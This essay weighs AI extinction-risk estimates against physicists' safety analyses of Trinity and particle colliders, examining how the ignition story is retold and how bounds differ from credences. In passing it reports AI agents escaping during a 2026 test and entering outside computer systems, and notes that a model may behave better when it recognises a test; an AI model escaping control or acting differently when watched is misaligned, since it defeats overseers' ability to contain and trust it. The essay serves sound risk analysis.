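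This is the reasoning of Pascal's wager. In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if they think he probably doesn't exist, because any chance of an infinite reward is worth more than whatever they give up by believing. Such reasoning seems to prove far too much, because there are many possible gods, and some might punish belief in the wrong one. Hiller and Hasan make a similar point in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023), about a stranger who promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but he can always offset that by promising more. They answer that there are "many muggers", meaning that keeping the wallet might also, by some equally improbable route, lead to an enormous reward.

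Leben counts a danger only if it passes a "plausibility threshold," which lets him avoid concluding that the collider should have been stopped. He suggests that Rössler's black hole scenario may fail and that AI risk passes, partly because several research groups have devoted millions of dollars' worth of thought to it. But the amount of research is a poor test of plausibility, since physicists also worked hard on the collider scenarios and could dismiss them because of what that work showed.

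Even after counting the risk of extinction from AI, Leben concludes that people should build it. He thinks it is also plausible that humanity would die out without a superintelligence to protect it. The two infinite losses then cancel out, leaving only ordinary benefits such as an end to poverty and disease. But infinite losses cancel only if their probabilities don't matter. By the same reasoning, humanity should accept a 50% chance of extinction from AI to avoid a 1% chance of extinction without it. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to compare the two probabilities, and Leben doesn't give either one.

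The comparison to Pascal's wager is weaker when the stated chance of catastrophe is 10%. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone amounts to eight expected deaths (the probability multiplied by the number of people who would die). Many ordinary projects risk that many lives, so the case for stopping must rely on something else, such as the value of all future generations. A 10% chance amounts to 800 million expected deaths, which is alarming even without counting future generations or infinite stakes. An equally unlikely benefit can offset the mugger's threat, but a 10% danger from AI could be offset only if stopping AI carried a danger of about the same size.

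*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, argues that the risk is too large for the comparison with Pascal to apply. It gives the example of a library that hands out free ice cream one day a week, where someone who visits without knowing which day it is would not be betting on an infinitesimal chance. When pressed for a number, the essayist put the chance of extinction within ten years at "maybe 1%", about the share of people who have red hair. A commenter replied that the comparison is aimed at a different claim, that even a minute reduction in the risk outweighs everything else because so many people might live in the future. That is a reasonable criticism of some arguments for working on AI safety, but it doesn't affect the ordinary case for acting against a 10% risk.

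One person's chance of preventing a catastrophe may be tiny even if the catastrophe is likely. *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either* (Wiblin, 2012) compares this to voting, which people consider worthwhile although a single vote almost never decides an election.

Many sceptics would reject the 10% itself. Pinker argues that a probability for an event like this only expresses someone's confidence, and to Ball, Hubinger's figure seems "plucked out of thin air". This is a fair complaint about the number, but it doesn't show that the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) proposes its title as a slogan for the principle that the greater the possible damage, the less likely it needs to be before people take it seriously. Taking a danger seriously may only mean investigating it, as CERN did. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks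 real* similarly advises policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent problems but also to understand the existential threat, because safety measures will become necessary as AI approaches human intelligence.

### Why physicists stopped worrying

The physics fears faded because physicists analyzed the specific dangers, not because earlier doomsdays had failed to happen. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the energy that burning air would gain with the energy it would lose. For colliders, popular accounts such as IFLScience's *Black holes, weird particles, and false vacuum decay* often go no further than saying that nature bombards the Earth with more energetic particles than any machine can produce. Physicists knew this argument had a gap, because black holes made by cosmic rays would move faster than those made in a collider. Physics World reports that John Ellis later described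 how his colleagues took "months" out of their research to work out what black holes from the LHC would be like.

Past survival is also biased evidence, because nobody is left to record a true alarm about extinction. If 100 planets each faced ten alarms, and each alarm had a 10% chance of being real, about 35 planets would survive, and their historians would find that all ten alarms had been false. Historians on planets where the alarms were never dangerous would find the same. So the historians can't tell from a perfect record alone which kind of planet they live on.

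Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give this bias. One reply is that the safe planets have more survivors, 100 planets' worth against 35, so a person who finds herself alive should lean towards thinking that the alarms were harmless. The bias also affects only dangers that would have killed everyone. Famine, a third world war and a computer crash would have left people to write about them, so their absence is good evidence against the people who predicted them. Most of the items on Mueller's and Lewis's lists therefore still count as evidence, but they are also the items that least resemble AI extinction.

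A sceptic who follows the physicists' example needs reasons to think that AI in particular is safe, and some sceptics offer them. Pinker thinks that people who fear an AI with a will to power confuse intelligence with dominance. He argues that the two go together in humans because of how we evolved, but that a designed intelligence need not have a drive to dominate. He also rejects the fear that an AI will destroy us by pursuing a badly chosen goal, because he finds it absurd that people capable of building an all-powerful machine would put it in charge without testing it.

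Recent events make it less absurd to think that gifted people could mistakenly give a machine control of the world. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. Ball reports that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell blames the company, whose engineers had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Mitchell's explanation makes the AI seem less monstrous, but it also implies that very gifted people made a basic mistake, though a far smaller one than giving a machine control of the world.

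The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that even if a superintelligent AI wanted to take over, somebody would have to explain how it could kill every human, and he says he has never seen a sophisticated attempt. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that Coxon has admitted it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". The same article cites a study by the research organisation RAND that found AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the command systems have strict safeguards. That could change if armed forces gave AI a role in the decision to use them.

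This is closer to what the physicists did, since it takes one route to disaster and looks for something that would block it. But Konopinski and his colleagues could treat the burning of the atmosphere as one process that had to obey known laws. Showing that one route to an AI catastrophe is blocked doesn't rule out the others. A chess player facing a champion can expect to lose without knowing how, although killing everyone would be much harder than winning at chess.

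### Insiders who are still worried

The physicists' calculations generally reassured them, while many AI insiders remain alarmed after years of study. It is less clear that these insiders are growing more worried. Marks sees more concern among Anthropic's senior staff, but Hinton's latest estimate is at the bottom of his earlier range, and LeCun was never alarmed.

Sceptics give several reasons not to defer to worried insiders. Ball believes that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but thinks that working in the industry makes people less reliable judges of it. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he adds that the media assume the people who make the technology must know best. Marcus also accepts that the insiders are sincere, but doubts that they know much about how the world works outside their speciality. Benthall argues that whether an AI could help to create a virus that kills everyone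 depends on facts about viruses, which AI researchers have not established.

This is the best objection to relying on insiders, but it also applies to confident sceptics. A psychologist or political scientist is no better placed than an insider to judge an engineered virus. Outside expertise would help most if virologists, military planners and others examined each route to catastrophe in turn, as RAND has begun to do.

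Self-selection also inflates the estimates that AI safety researchers give. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out that people who study the evidence and conclude that extinction is near take jobs trying to prevent it, while those who conclude otherwise do something else. The first group then work together, and a 50% chance can sound moderate next to a colleague's 99%. This helps explain why safety teams are so worried, but it explains less about the 2022 survey results because that survey covered AI researchers in general. Even there, worried researchers may have been more likely to reply.

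The last argument is that AI companies benefit from alarm. Marcus says that investors put in billions more every time someone warns that AI will kill us all, and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who advises OpenAI on frontier risks, told the Associated Press that such stories help the companies recruit. But financial interest doesn't easily explain why Hinton left Google to talk about the danger, and a company that persuades the public its product may kill them also invites regulation. The physicists had interests too, but outsiders could check their calculations. A sceptic who distrusts AI insiders has good reason to set aside their 10% estimate, but needs other evidence to support a lower one.

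## How accurately AI writers retell the ignition story

Critics, defenders and sceptics of AI companies disagree about what the ignition story implies, and often about what happened. In some versions, Compton calculated the odds of disaster before the Trinity test. In others, nobody calculated anything until afterwards, or the physicists thought they might ignite the atmosphere and went ahead anyway. Some of these mistakes don't affect the arguments that use the story, but others leave an argument without its main evidence.

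### Three versions of one number

Buck gave Compton's limit as about three in a million. The Guardian, reporting on Tegmark's proposal in 2025, printed "one in three million", which is a ninth of Buck's figure. The paper behind the proposal, by Engels and colleagues, gives 3×10⁻⁵, which is ten times Buck's figure. The Guardian's figure and the paper's therefore differ by a factor of 90.

The Guardian's mistake predates the AI debate. In 2015, John Horgan added a note to his Scientific American article that gave the same wrong figure in almost the same words, and he repeated it in 2023. HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019) gives no figure and says Compton wanted work to stop if there was "even the slightest chance" of the catastrophe.

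| Version | Chance given | How many times larger 10% is | How many times larger 0.01% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buck, 1959 | Three in a million | 33,000 | 33 |
| The Guardian, 2025 | One in three million | 300,000 | 300 |
| Engels and colleagues, 2025 | Three in 100,000 | 3,300 | 3 |

The last column uses Dean Ball's off-the-cuff P(doom). Even his figure is higher than all three versions of Compton's number, so a critic who compares that number with a 10% risk from AI can misquote Compton badly without changing the conclusion.

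It matters more whether the number was a limit or an estimate. Buck presented it as the most risk Compton would accept. The Guardian says he approved the test after "calculating the odds", and Engels and colleagues say Compton and his colleagues estimated the probability and that the estimate made him support the test. Buck partly invited this reading by remarking that the calculated figure was "slightly less" than the limit, but it would be a strange coincidence if a real calculation came out just under a limit Compton had chosen beforehand.

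Bethe told Horgan in 1991 that Compton was still worried when he spoke to Buck because he had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's "much better" ones. The famous number is therefore a novelist's report of what Compton remembered 14 years after the test, and Compton may not have known the calculations well.

If the number was a limit, it is a precedent for an AI company announcing the odds of catastrophe at which it would stop. That is simpler than calculating a Compton constant because it doesn't require a theory of superintelligence. A company could do it now, before it knows whether its own risk estimate will exceed the limit.

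### What the physicists had calculated by July 1945

*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* is dated 14 August 1946, 13 months after the Trinity test, but some writers place it before the test. HotAir says that Teller and Konopinski announced their findings in the report six months before Trinity. Someone pasted the same paragraph into a reply to an online thought experiment set in April 1945, as evidence of how careful the scientists had been.

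Matheny made the reverse mistake. On the website of CSET, his Georgetown centre at the time, he wrote that the calculations were done "only after the Trinity Test". Both mistakes probably come from treating one famous report as the whole of the work, which means placing either the report before the test or the calculations after it.

Bethe said his 1942 calculation soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer. Compton took the danger more seriously. Teller said in an interview for the Web of Stories archive that Compton considered the danger one of the main arguments for giving the bomb's designers a separate place to work.

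Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an unpublished report on ignition in 1943. The official history of Los Alamos, compiled after the war, also describes calculations from the project's early period. The calculations used pessimistic assumptions like those in the 1946 report. At a temperature of 3 MeV, the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. That temperature is about a hundred times what it takes to ignite deuterium, and it exceeds anything a fission bomb could produce by an even larger factor. The historians may have attributed some later figures to the earlier work, but their account agrees with Bethe's about when the physicists settled the question.

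Wiescher and Langanke (2024) point out in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that before the test nobody had data on how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so ignition "could not be deemed impossible". According to their account of Compton's memoir, Compton and Oppenheimer had agreed in 1942 that they would need further experiments to be sure. Those experiments came years after the bomb, in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion of nitrogen and similar nuclei. Alexander Zucker, who used the accelerator as a young physicist, recalled that for security reasons nobody told him directly why the results were wanted. The measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller and his co-authors had assumed.

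The missing data is less alarming than it sounds, because a calculation can use an assumed maximum fusion rate instead of the true rate, as long as the true rate isn't higher. Still, in October 1945 Teller, who had worked on the problem from the start, wrote to Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He added that the risks had been greater at Trinity, because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from known facts. He was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to exaggerate the earlier doubts. Even so, his letter is the best evidence that some uncertainty remained in July 1945.

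In a comment that Horgan published with his 2023 article, Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, writes that Teller asked the physicist Gregory Breit and his group to redo the ignition analysis from first principles in 1951. They found some better ways to approach the problem and reached essentially the same conclusion. This weakens Häggström's comparison between the ignition report's call for further work and OpenAI's similar remark about GPT-4, because the physicists had at least some of that work done before the first test of the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful kind of bomb.

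### Fermi's ten per cent

Matheny also said that "by one account" Fermi put the chance of ignition as high as 10%. If Fermi, the most respected experimenter at Los Alamos, meant it, he gave the atomic bomb about the same chance of causing a catastrophe as Hubinger now gives AI.

Daniel Ellsberg's book *The Doomsday Machine* quotes a source in which Fermi says before the test that it would be a miracle if the atmosphere ignited, and that he puts the chance of a miracle at about 10%. This hardly makes sense as a serious estimate, because people don't call something a miracle if they expect it one time in ten. It sounds like a joke, and Fermi was making others like it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remembered being annoyed when Fermi offered his colleagues wagers on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy the whole world or only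 New Mexico. His recollection appears in an extract from Garrett Graff's oral history of the bomb, posted on Slashdot.

Bethe said that Fermi "of course, didn't believe that this was possible" and offered the bet to relieve the tension. Inside Science likewise describes the bets as a joke made when physicists already knew that ignition was impossible. Even if the bet had been serious, we couldn't infer from it what odds Fermi believed in, because nobody could have collected winnings if the world had ended. The Economist handles the wager well by adding that the test was less reckless than the bet suggests.

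The joke may have had some real unease behind it. James Conant, a chemist and one of the project's senior administrators, was startled by how long the flash lasted. He wrote that he first thought the atmosphere had caught fire, as people had joked minutes earlier. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was sick of the subject by 1991 and played down how much concern had lingered in 1945. He only partly accepts Ellsberg's case that the scientists were more worried than they later admitted, but he thinks Ellsberg shows that the idea was harder to dismiss at the time than Bethe suggested. Conant's moment of fear on seeing the first nuclear explosion is easy to believe, but it is very different from a considered estimate of 10% by Fermi.

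### The film and Zhao's comment

Many people know the story from Christopher Nolan's 2023 film *Oppenheimer*, in which Oppenheimer tells Groves before the test that the chances of destroying the world are "near zero". The line is at best a dramatisation, but people repeat it as history, and its wording changes in the retelling. Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth’s atmosphere on fire?* uses the scene to introduce the physics, but it has Groves refer to a "non-zero" chance, which makes a line meant to reassure sound like a warning.

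The film also has Oppenheimer take the problem to Albert Einstein, who had no part in the project, instead of to Compton. Nolan told *The New York Times* that he used Einstein because everyone knows who he is. Wellerstein thinks the film makes it reasonably clear that the scientists didn't expect a disaster, and that a non-scientist like Groves might still find the way they talked about probabilities unnerving. But by putting the exchange so close to the test, the film makes the question seem open when the people who had worked on it thought they had answered it.

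Commenting on the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, Alex Zhao wrote that the Manhattan Project feared it might ignite "all of the oxygen in the atmosphere" (akrolsmir preserved the comment). The physicists were worried about nitrogen, whose nuclei are easier to break up than oxygen's. In other versions the sea catches fire, as Compton feared it might. Teller called that idea "quite wrong", because the heavy hydrogen nuclei in seawater are too far apart. Scientists at the Livermore laboratory reran the calculations in the 1970s and found that igniting the oceans would take 20 times as much heavy hydrogen as they contain, and a bomb so big that Wellerstein can't imagine anyone building it.

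Zhao's warning is about how people behave in an arms race, so none of this affects it. Axios summarised it without mentioning the atmosphere. The part that matters is his claim that the scientists ran the test while they still thought it might ignite the atmosphere.

A detailed rebuttal published online in August 2026 divides Zhao's story into three claims: that scientists on the project raised the alarm, that Oppenheimer told Groves the chances were near zero, and that they then ran the test without knowing whether everyone would die. The rebuttal accepts the first claim, but calls the second a dramatisation at best and the third entirely false. Most of its evidence comes from the 1946 report. It estimates that the Trinity bomb was about a hundred million times too weak to heat enough air.

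That is excellent evidence that the world was never in danger, but weaker evidence of what anyone believed in July 1945, because the report came later. The earlier calculations and Bethe's testimony supply most of the missing evidence. When Horgan asked Bethe whether he had been completely certain at the time of the test, he said yes. His only worry was that the initiator, a part he had helped to design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle. "Entirely false" is a little too strong, given what Teller wrote to Fermi three months after the test. But the rebuttal is right on the main point, since the scientists who had done the calculations did not think they were putting the world at risk.

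### Which arguments need a gamble

Zhao's argument relies on the Manhattan Project as an example of people accepting a terrible risk because they feared a rival, but the historical record doesn't support this. The scientists checked the risk and got a reassuring answer, so nobody knows what they would have done with a frightening one. Zhao may still be right about races, but other signatories of the statement offer better evidence from their own industry. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, writes that competition seems to push all the AI companies to minimise their work on catastrophic risks, although most of the industry's leaders think there is an uncomfortably high chance of things going terribly wrong.

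AI developers also can't excuse their own risks by saying that the Trinity physicists knowingly took a chance with everyone's life and it turned out well, because the physicists didn't believe they were taking that chance.

Häggström's argument requires only that the physicists' reassuring answer was not yet conclusive, not that they gambled. Teller's letter supports this better than the sentence Häggström quotes from the 1946 report, because the letter describes what was known at the time of the test. Matheny's advice to assess risks beforehand also still holds once his dates are corrected, but the physicists then become an example to follow instead of a warning.

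Critics of frontier AI development need only hold developers to the standard the physicists professed, whether Compton's reported limit or Bethe's certainty. They can do so without claiming that anyone took a risk in 1945. Repeating the 10% story because it is frightening weakens their best comparison. If Fermi had seriously believed in a 10% chance of ignition and helped with the test anyway, he would have accepted about the same odds as the AI developers they condemn, and the Manhattan Project would be a poor model of restraint.

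## Whether a physicist's bound can be compared with an expert's opinion about AI

Critics of AI companies often point out that an expert's P(doom) is thousands or millions of times larger than a physicist's bound. The arithmetic is right, but the physicists derived their bounds from theory and observation, while AI experts are mostly reporting what they believe. If this difference means the numbers can't be compared, the analogy is much weaker.

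The comparison is difficult partly because people use "probability" for several different things. A physical chance is a fact about the world, whatever anyone believes. For example, about half of a large batch of radioactive atoms will decay within one half-life. An upper bound is the conclusion of an argument, and it holds only if the argument is sound. A credence, such as Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, is a person's degree of belief given the evidence, so two sensible people who know different things can have different credences about the same event.

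### Impossible but not certain

When Bethe wrote in 1976 that ignition was "simply impossible", he was right about the physical chance. The Army could have exploded the Trinity bomb a million times without igniting the air. Wiescher and Langanke are also right that nobody could strictly rule ignition out before the test, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses. Both claims can be true because Bethe was describing nature, while Wiescher and Langanke are describing the evidence physicists had in 1945. Similarly, a 200-digit number is either prime or not, but someone who hasn't tested it can only say how likely it seems to be prime.

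Bethe had strong grounds for his conclusion. His 1946 article explained that a bomb's casing and other inert parts absorb so much heat that the surrounding air or water reaches only about a million degrees, compared with about 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Even at the star's temperature, the most likely reactions would release too little energy to keep themselves going, by a factor of at least 10²⁶. He also had evidence from the stars, which contain the same elements as air and water. If those elements reacted easily at such temperatures, the stars would have used them up or would produce far more energy. He treated this only as supporting evidence, because estimates of the temperature inside a star also relied on theory.

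The factor of 10²⁶ measures how wrong the physics would have to be for air or water to burn. It isn't a probability, because it doesn't measure how likely the physics is to be wrong. At the end of his article, Bethe allowed that some scientists might see "a remote chance" of an error in theoretical physics that would invalidate the prediction. He didn't estimate that chance, and he thought the danger of nuclear war was immeasurably greater.

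Later evidence lowered people's credence in even this remote chance, although the physical chance had been zero all along. Oak Ridge measured the fusion of nitrogen in the 1950s, and in 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb about 2,500 times as powerful as the one at Trinity. Inside Science reports that in the 1970s Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore laboratory, told the American government that ignition was "completely impossible" even with bombs of unrealistically high yield.

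### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to turn a calculated probability into a credence. The three, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A).

P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|¬A) is the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. A safety report can supply only the first. P(A) is the chance that the argument is sound, and P(¬A) is the chance that it is flawed.

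Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument solid and gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the reported one in a billion, so the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

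Bethe's claim that ignition was impossible sets P(X|A) to zero but leaves the second term unchanged. The table starts with the example from *Probing the Improbable* and then varies the numbers.

| What the report concludes | Chance that it is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | One in 1,000 | One in 1,000 | About one in a million |
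| Impossible | One in 1,000 | One in 1,000 | One in a million |
| One in a billion | One in 1,000 | One in a billion | One in a billion |
| One in a billion | One in 1,000 | One in 10 | About one in 10,000 |
| 10% | One in 1,000 | 20% | 10.01% |

A small doubt about the argument can greatly change a tiny probability but has little effect on a large one. The result also depends heavily on the third column, which is usually the hardest to estimate.

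Ord and colleagues looked for evidence on how often scientific arguments fail. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted only about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many serious mistakes never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time, although lives may depend on it. People who assess global risks are probably better at arithmetic than hospital staff and have more time to check, so Ord and colleagues suggest a rate of about one mistake per thousand simple calculations.

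Writers on this subject make such slips too. In its summary of the RHIC bounds, AI Impacts translates 10⁻⁵ as "one in ten thousand", which is ten times too high.

A calculation with no arithmetic errors can still be wrong if the theory behind it is mistaken. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its true age. He did not know that radioactive decay heats the Earth, because nobody had discovered this yet.

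### Castle Bravo

A scientist can also have the right theory but apply it with a model that leaves something out. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in a test called Castle Bravo. Its designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, a talk about the risks of superintelligence, explains that the fuel contained two kinds of lithium and that the designers thought only lithium-6 would add to the explosion. But the lithium-7 also turned into tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, including one fisherman who died.

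Nine years after Trinity, some of the world's best nuclear physicists overlooked an important reaction in a device they had designed themselves. Nielsen is glad that their mistake was about lithium and not nitrogen. They were wrong by a factor of 2.5, and an error that large would have exceeded the ignition study's narrowest safety factor of 1.6.

But the predicted yield for Bravo was a best estimate, which could turn out too low or too high. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed the worst, which protected their result if nitrogen proved more reactive than anyone expected, roughly as lithium-7 did in Bravo. Their safety factor of 1.6 also applied only at a temperature far higher than the Trinity bomb could reach. Bravo is good evidence that nuclear physicists can miss something important, but it does little to show that the ignition study came close to being wrong.

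### The verdict on the colliders

The strangelet calculation by Dar and colleagues takes about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. That is more than a million times the bound of 2×10⁻⁹ a year that Ord and colleagues quote from the calculation.

In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the physicists who made its safety case had ignored the bias in reasoning from our own survival. This is a good example of experts missing something, but the collider was still safe. After correcting for the bias, Tegmark and Bostrom found a risk of less than 10⁻¹² a year.

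For the LHC, Ord and colleagues started from a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least the 6.5 billion people then alive, so the chance of disaster had to be below 1.5×10⁻⁷ to stay under that limit. Even if only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality had a serious error, the chance of disaster given such an error would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume so low a figure without a substantial argument, and concluded that the safety report "should not be the final word". They wanted a group with expertise beyond physics to do more work, though they expected the LHC to go ahead without it.

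*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the LHC's black hole study, put the risk below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at the same Oxford institute. That figure may follow from the physics, but no one can be that confident that they haven't made a mistake.

Ord and colleagues are right that nobody should take such a number at face value, but their doubts about the LHC itself are less convincing. When Schneier (2009), in *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events*, posted their abstract on his security blog, a reader named Randall objected that a flawed proof of safety is not evidence of danger. Suppose he published a paper arguing that no pink unicorn would ever impale him. If one paper in 10,000 is wrong, that doesn't give him a one-in-10,000 chance of being impaled. Another reader, Rob Adams, invented the "pencilet", a hypothetical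 state of matter that turns the universe into pencil if someone drops a pencil fast enough. Using made-up probabilities, he announced that dropping one would cause millions of expected deaths. (His numbers actually give 60,000.)

The formula can handle both examples. If the unicorn paper is flawed, the chance of impalement is still practically zero, so the second term is too. Ord and colleagues answer the pencil case by arguing that, since there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, not dropping it is just as likely to be fatal. But these answers rely on a judgement about P(X|¬A), which Ord and colleagues did not estimate for the LHC.

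There were reasons to think the chance of disaster was low even if the safety study contained a mistake. For the LHC to make a dangerous black hole, space would need extra dimensions of the right size, and the black hole would have to lose its charge without evaporating. A mistake about white dwarfs in the study would not make any of this true. Another reader of the blog added that physicists had checked the LHC papers far more thoroughly than the average paper in the retraction statistics. *Probing the Improbable* praises Giddings and Mangano for combining several arguments, so that if one fails, the next still gives some protection.

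### AI without a theory

AI developers have no safety argument comparable to the physicists' bound. No accepted theory gives an upper limit on the risk from a superintelligence, and AI Impacts points out that there is also little data, because nobody has dealt with an intelligence more capable than all humans.

In the ignition study, physicists could calculate a safety factor because they knew the maximum values of some quantities. For example, the reaction they chose as the worst case releases at most 17.7 MeV. Nobody knows a similar maximum for the harm an AI could do. Nielsen worries most that a superintelligence would discover dangerous technologies ten or a hundred times faster than humans do, perhaps including some that are cheap to make and could end humanity. A complete safety argument would have to cover inventions that no human has thought of.

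In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne try to estimate the risk without such a theory. They describe four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful AI arrives, its goals might keep it from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that would. Humanity is doomed only if all four safeguards fail, so they calculate P(doom) by multiplying the probabilities that each one fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They count near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as doom, and they look ahead a few thousand years.

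The LHC's black hole argument has a similar structure, but its layers consist of physics, while the layers of the AI argument consist largely of judgement. Modest disagreements about each layer also add up to a large disagreement about P(doom), because the layers' chances of failing are multiplied together. If each of the four AI layers has a 56% chance of failing, P(doom) is about 10%. If each has about a 4% chance, P(doom) is about three in a million, which is Compton's reported limit. To meet that limit, an optimist would need to be about 96% confident in every layer, even after the others had failed, or extremely confident in one of them.

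This helps to explain why AI experts' figures range from a small fraction of 1% to near certainty. Gowers says that in some circles a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years is not an extreme position. The RHIC bounds also varied enormously, but Jaffe and colleagues wrote down the assumption behind each one, so a reader could see why the bounds differed and decide which assumptions to believe. When one AI researcher says 1% and another says 30%, a listener usually can't see which assumptions led to each figure, and so can't judge between them in the same way.

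Testing today's models is not a full substitute for a theory. Häggström warns that an AI that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Bad behaviour in a test is therefore more informative than good behaviour.

### Accidents small enough to study

Ord and colleagues recommend checking a risk estimate against smaller, more common disasters if the same theory predicts them. This was not possible for atmospheric ignition, because no earlier bomb had started a small runaway fire in the air. AI has had milder accidents, such as in 2026, when models under test entered outside organisations' computer systems without their developers intending it.

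These incidents are evidence against the view that developers could already keep their models within the limits they set. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, because breaking into a computer system is very different from killing everyone. How much they should change a person's P(doom) depends on how much more likely such incidents are if AI is going to cause a catastrophe than if it isn't. If they are twice as likely, someone who started at 10% should raise their estimate to about 18%, and someone who started at 1% should raise it to about 2%. Someone who thinks careless testing makes such incidents equally likely either way has no reason to change their estimate.

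The incidents make AI risk easier to study than the collider scenarios were. Carlo Graziani, another of Schneier's readers, distinguished risks with at least a little data from risks that theorists have only imagined. With data, he wrote, "the world actually pushes back upon our imaginations". If researchers recorded how often models exceed their limits, and under what conditions, a theory of AI risk could make testable predictions.

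The difficulty is extrapolating from small accidents to large ones. In 1946 Bethe was confident partly because the nuclei near a bomb would collide at lower energies than physicists already used in the laboratory. He thought extrapolating downwards was safe, but urged great caution about higher energies, where "new phenomena will certainly come in". AI researchers have to extrapolate upwards, from the models they have to much more capable ones. The collider physicists also had to consider new conditions, but they could point to cosmic rays, which have been causing collisions in nature for billions of years. There is no comparable natural record for superintelligence.

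### What the missing theory implies

Some people, including LeCun and Pinker, conclude that the stated figures mean very little, and they are right that nobody should treat 10% as a measurement. The formula in *Probing the Improbable* also gives the most extreme pessimists reason to lower their estimates. Suppose someone's argument implies a 99.99% chance of doom, but there is a one-in-five chance that the argument is flawed and a 10% chance of doom if it is. The overall chance of doom is then 82%. Tegmark's 90% for the Compton constant should likewise move towards the middle once he allows for doubts about his assumptions.

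But rejecting a number doesn't show that the risk is zero, or any other size. *Big bang, low bar* compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned that it might explode. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, and the essay calls the difference between their evidence and the evidence about AI "one of degree". When doing nothing is also a choice, people have to work with rough expert judgements.

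Those judgements can be compared with the physicists' work if both are expressed as credences. A critic shouldn't compare Hubinger's 10% directly with a calculated bound of one in a billion, because Hubinger was stating his overall belief and the bound leaves out the chance of a mistake. Allowing for mistakes raises the physicists' figure to about one in a million on the assumptions in the first row of the table, or one in 10,000 on the harsher assumptions in the fourth. Hubinger's figure is then 100,000 or 1,000 times higher than the physicists', rather than 100 million times higher.

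Compton's number is easier to compare with a P(doom), because it was reportedly the highest risk he would accept, not an estimate. By Buck's account, though, he meant to compare it with a calculated chance. If that calculation had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw would have meant even a 1% chance of disaster, the overall risk would have been ten in a million, which is above his limit no matter how low the calculated chance was. Critics who hold AI companies to Compton's limit should admit that a single calculation, even a very good one, might not be enough to meet it.

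Others conclude that the main problem is the lack of a safety argument for AI. Cappelen and colleagues want people who dismiss the risk to explain how humanity will survive, instead of only criticising stories about its destruction. Häggström similarly puts the burden of proof on developers. On this view, it hardly matters whether Hubinger's 10% should be 3% or 30%, because the physicists could explain why the disaster would not happen and AI developers can't.

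A missing safety argument isn't enough to justify stopping, for the reason Randall gave with his unicorn. A critic also needs some positive reason to think the disaster could happen. Nobody has proved that sending radio messages to other stars is safe, for example. AI Impacts describes how scientists have argued since about 2005 over whether such messages might attract hostile aliens. Supporters reply that aliens could probably detect our ordinary radio signals anyway, and neither side has convinced the other. For AI, there are at least two positive reasons for concern. Developers are trying to build systems more capable than people, and they have already had trouble controlling weaker ones.

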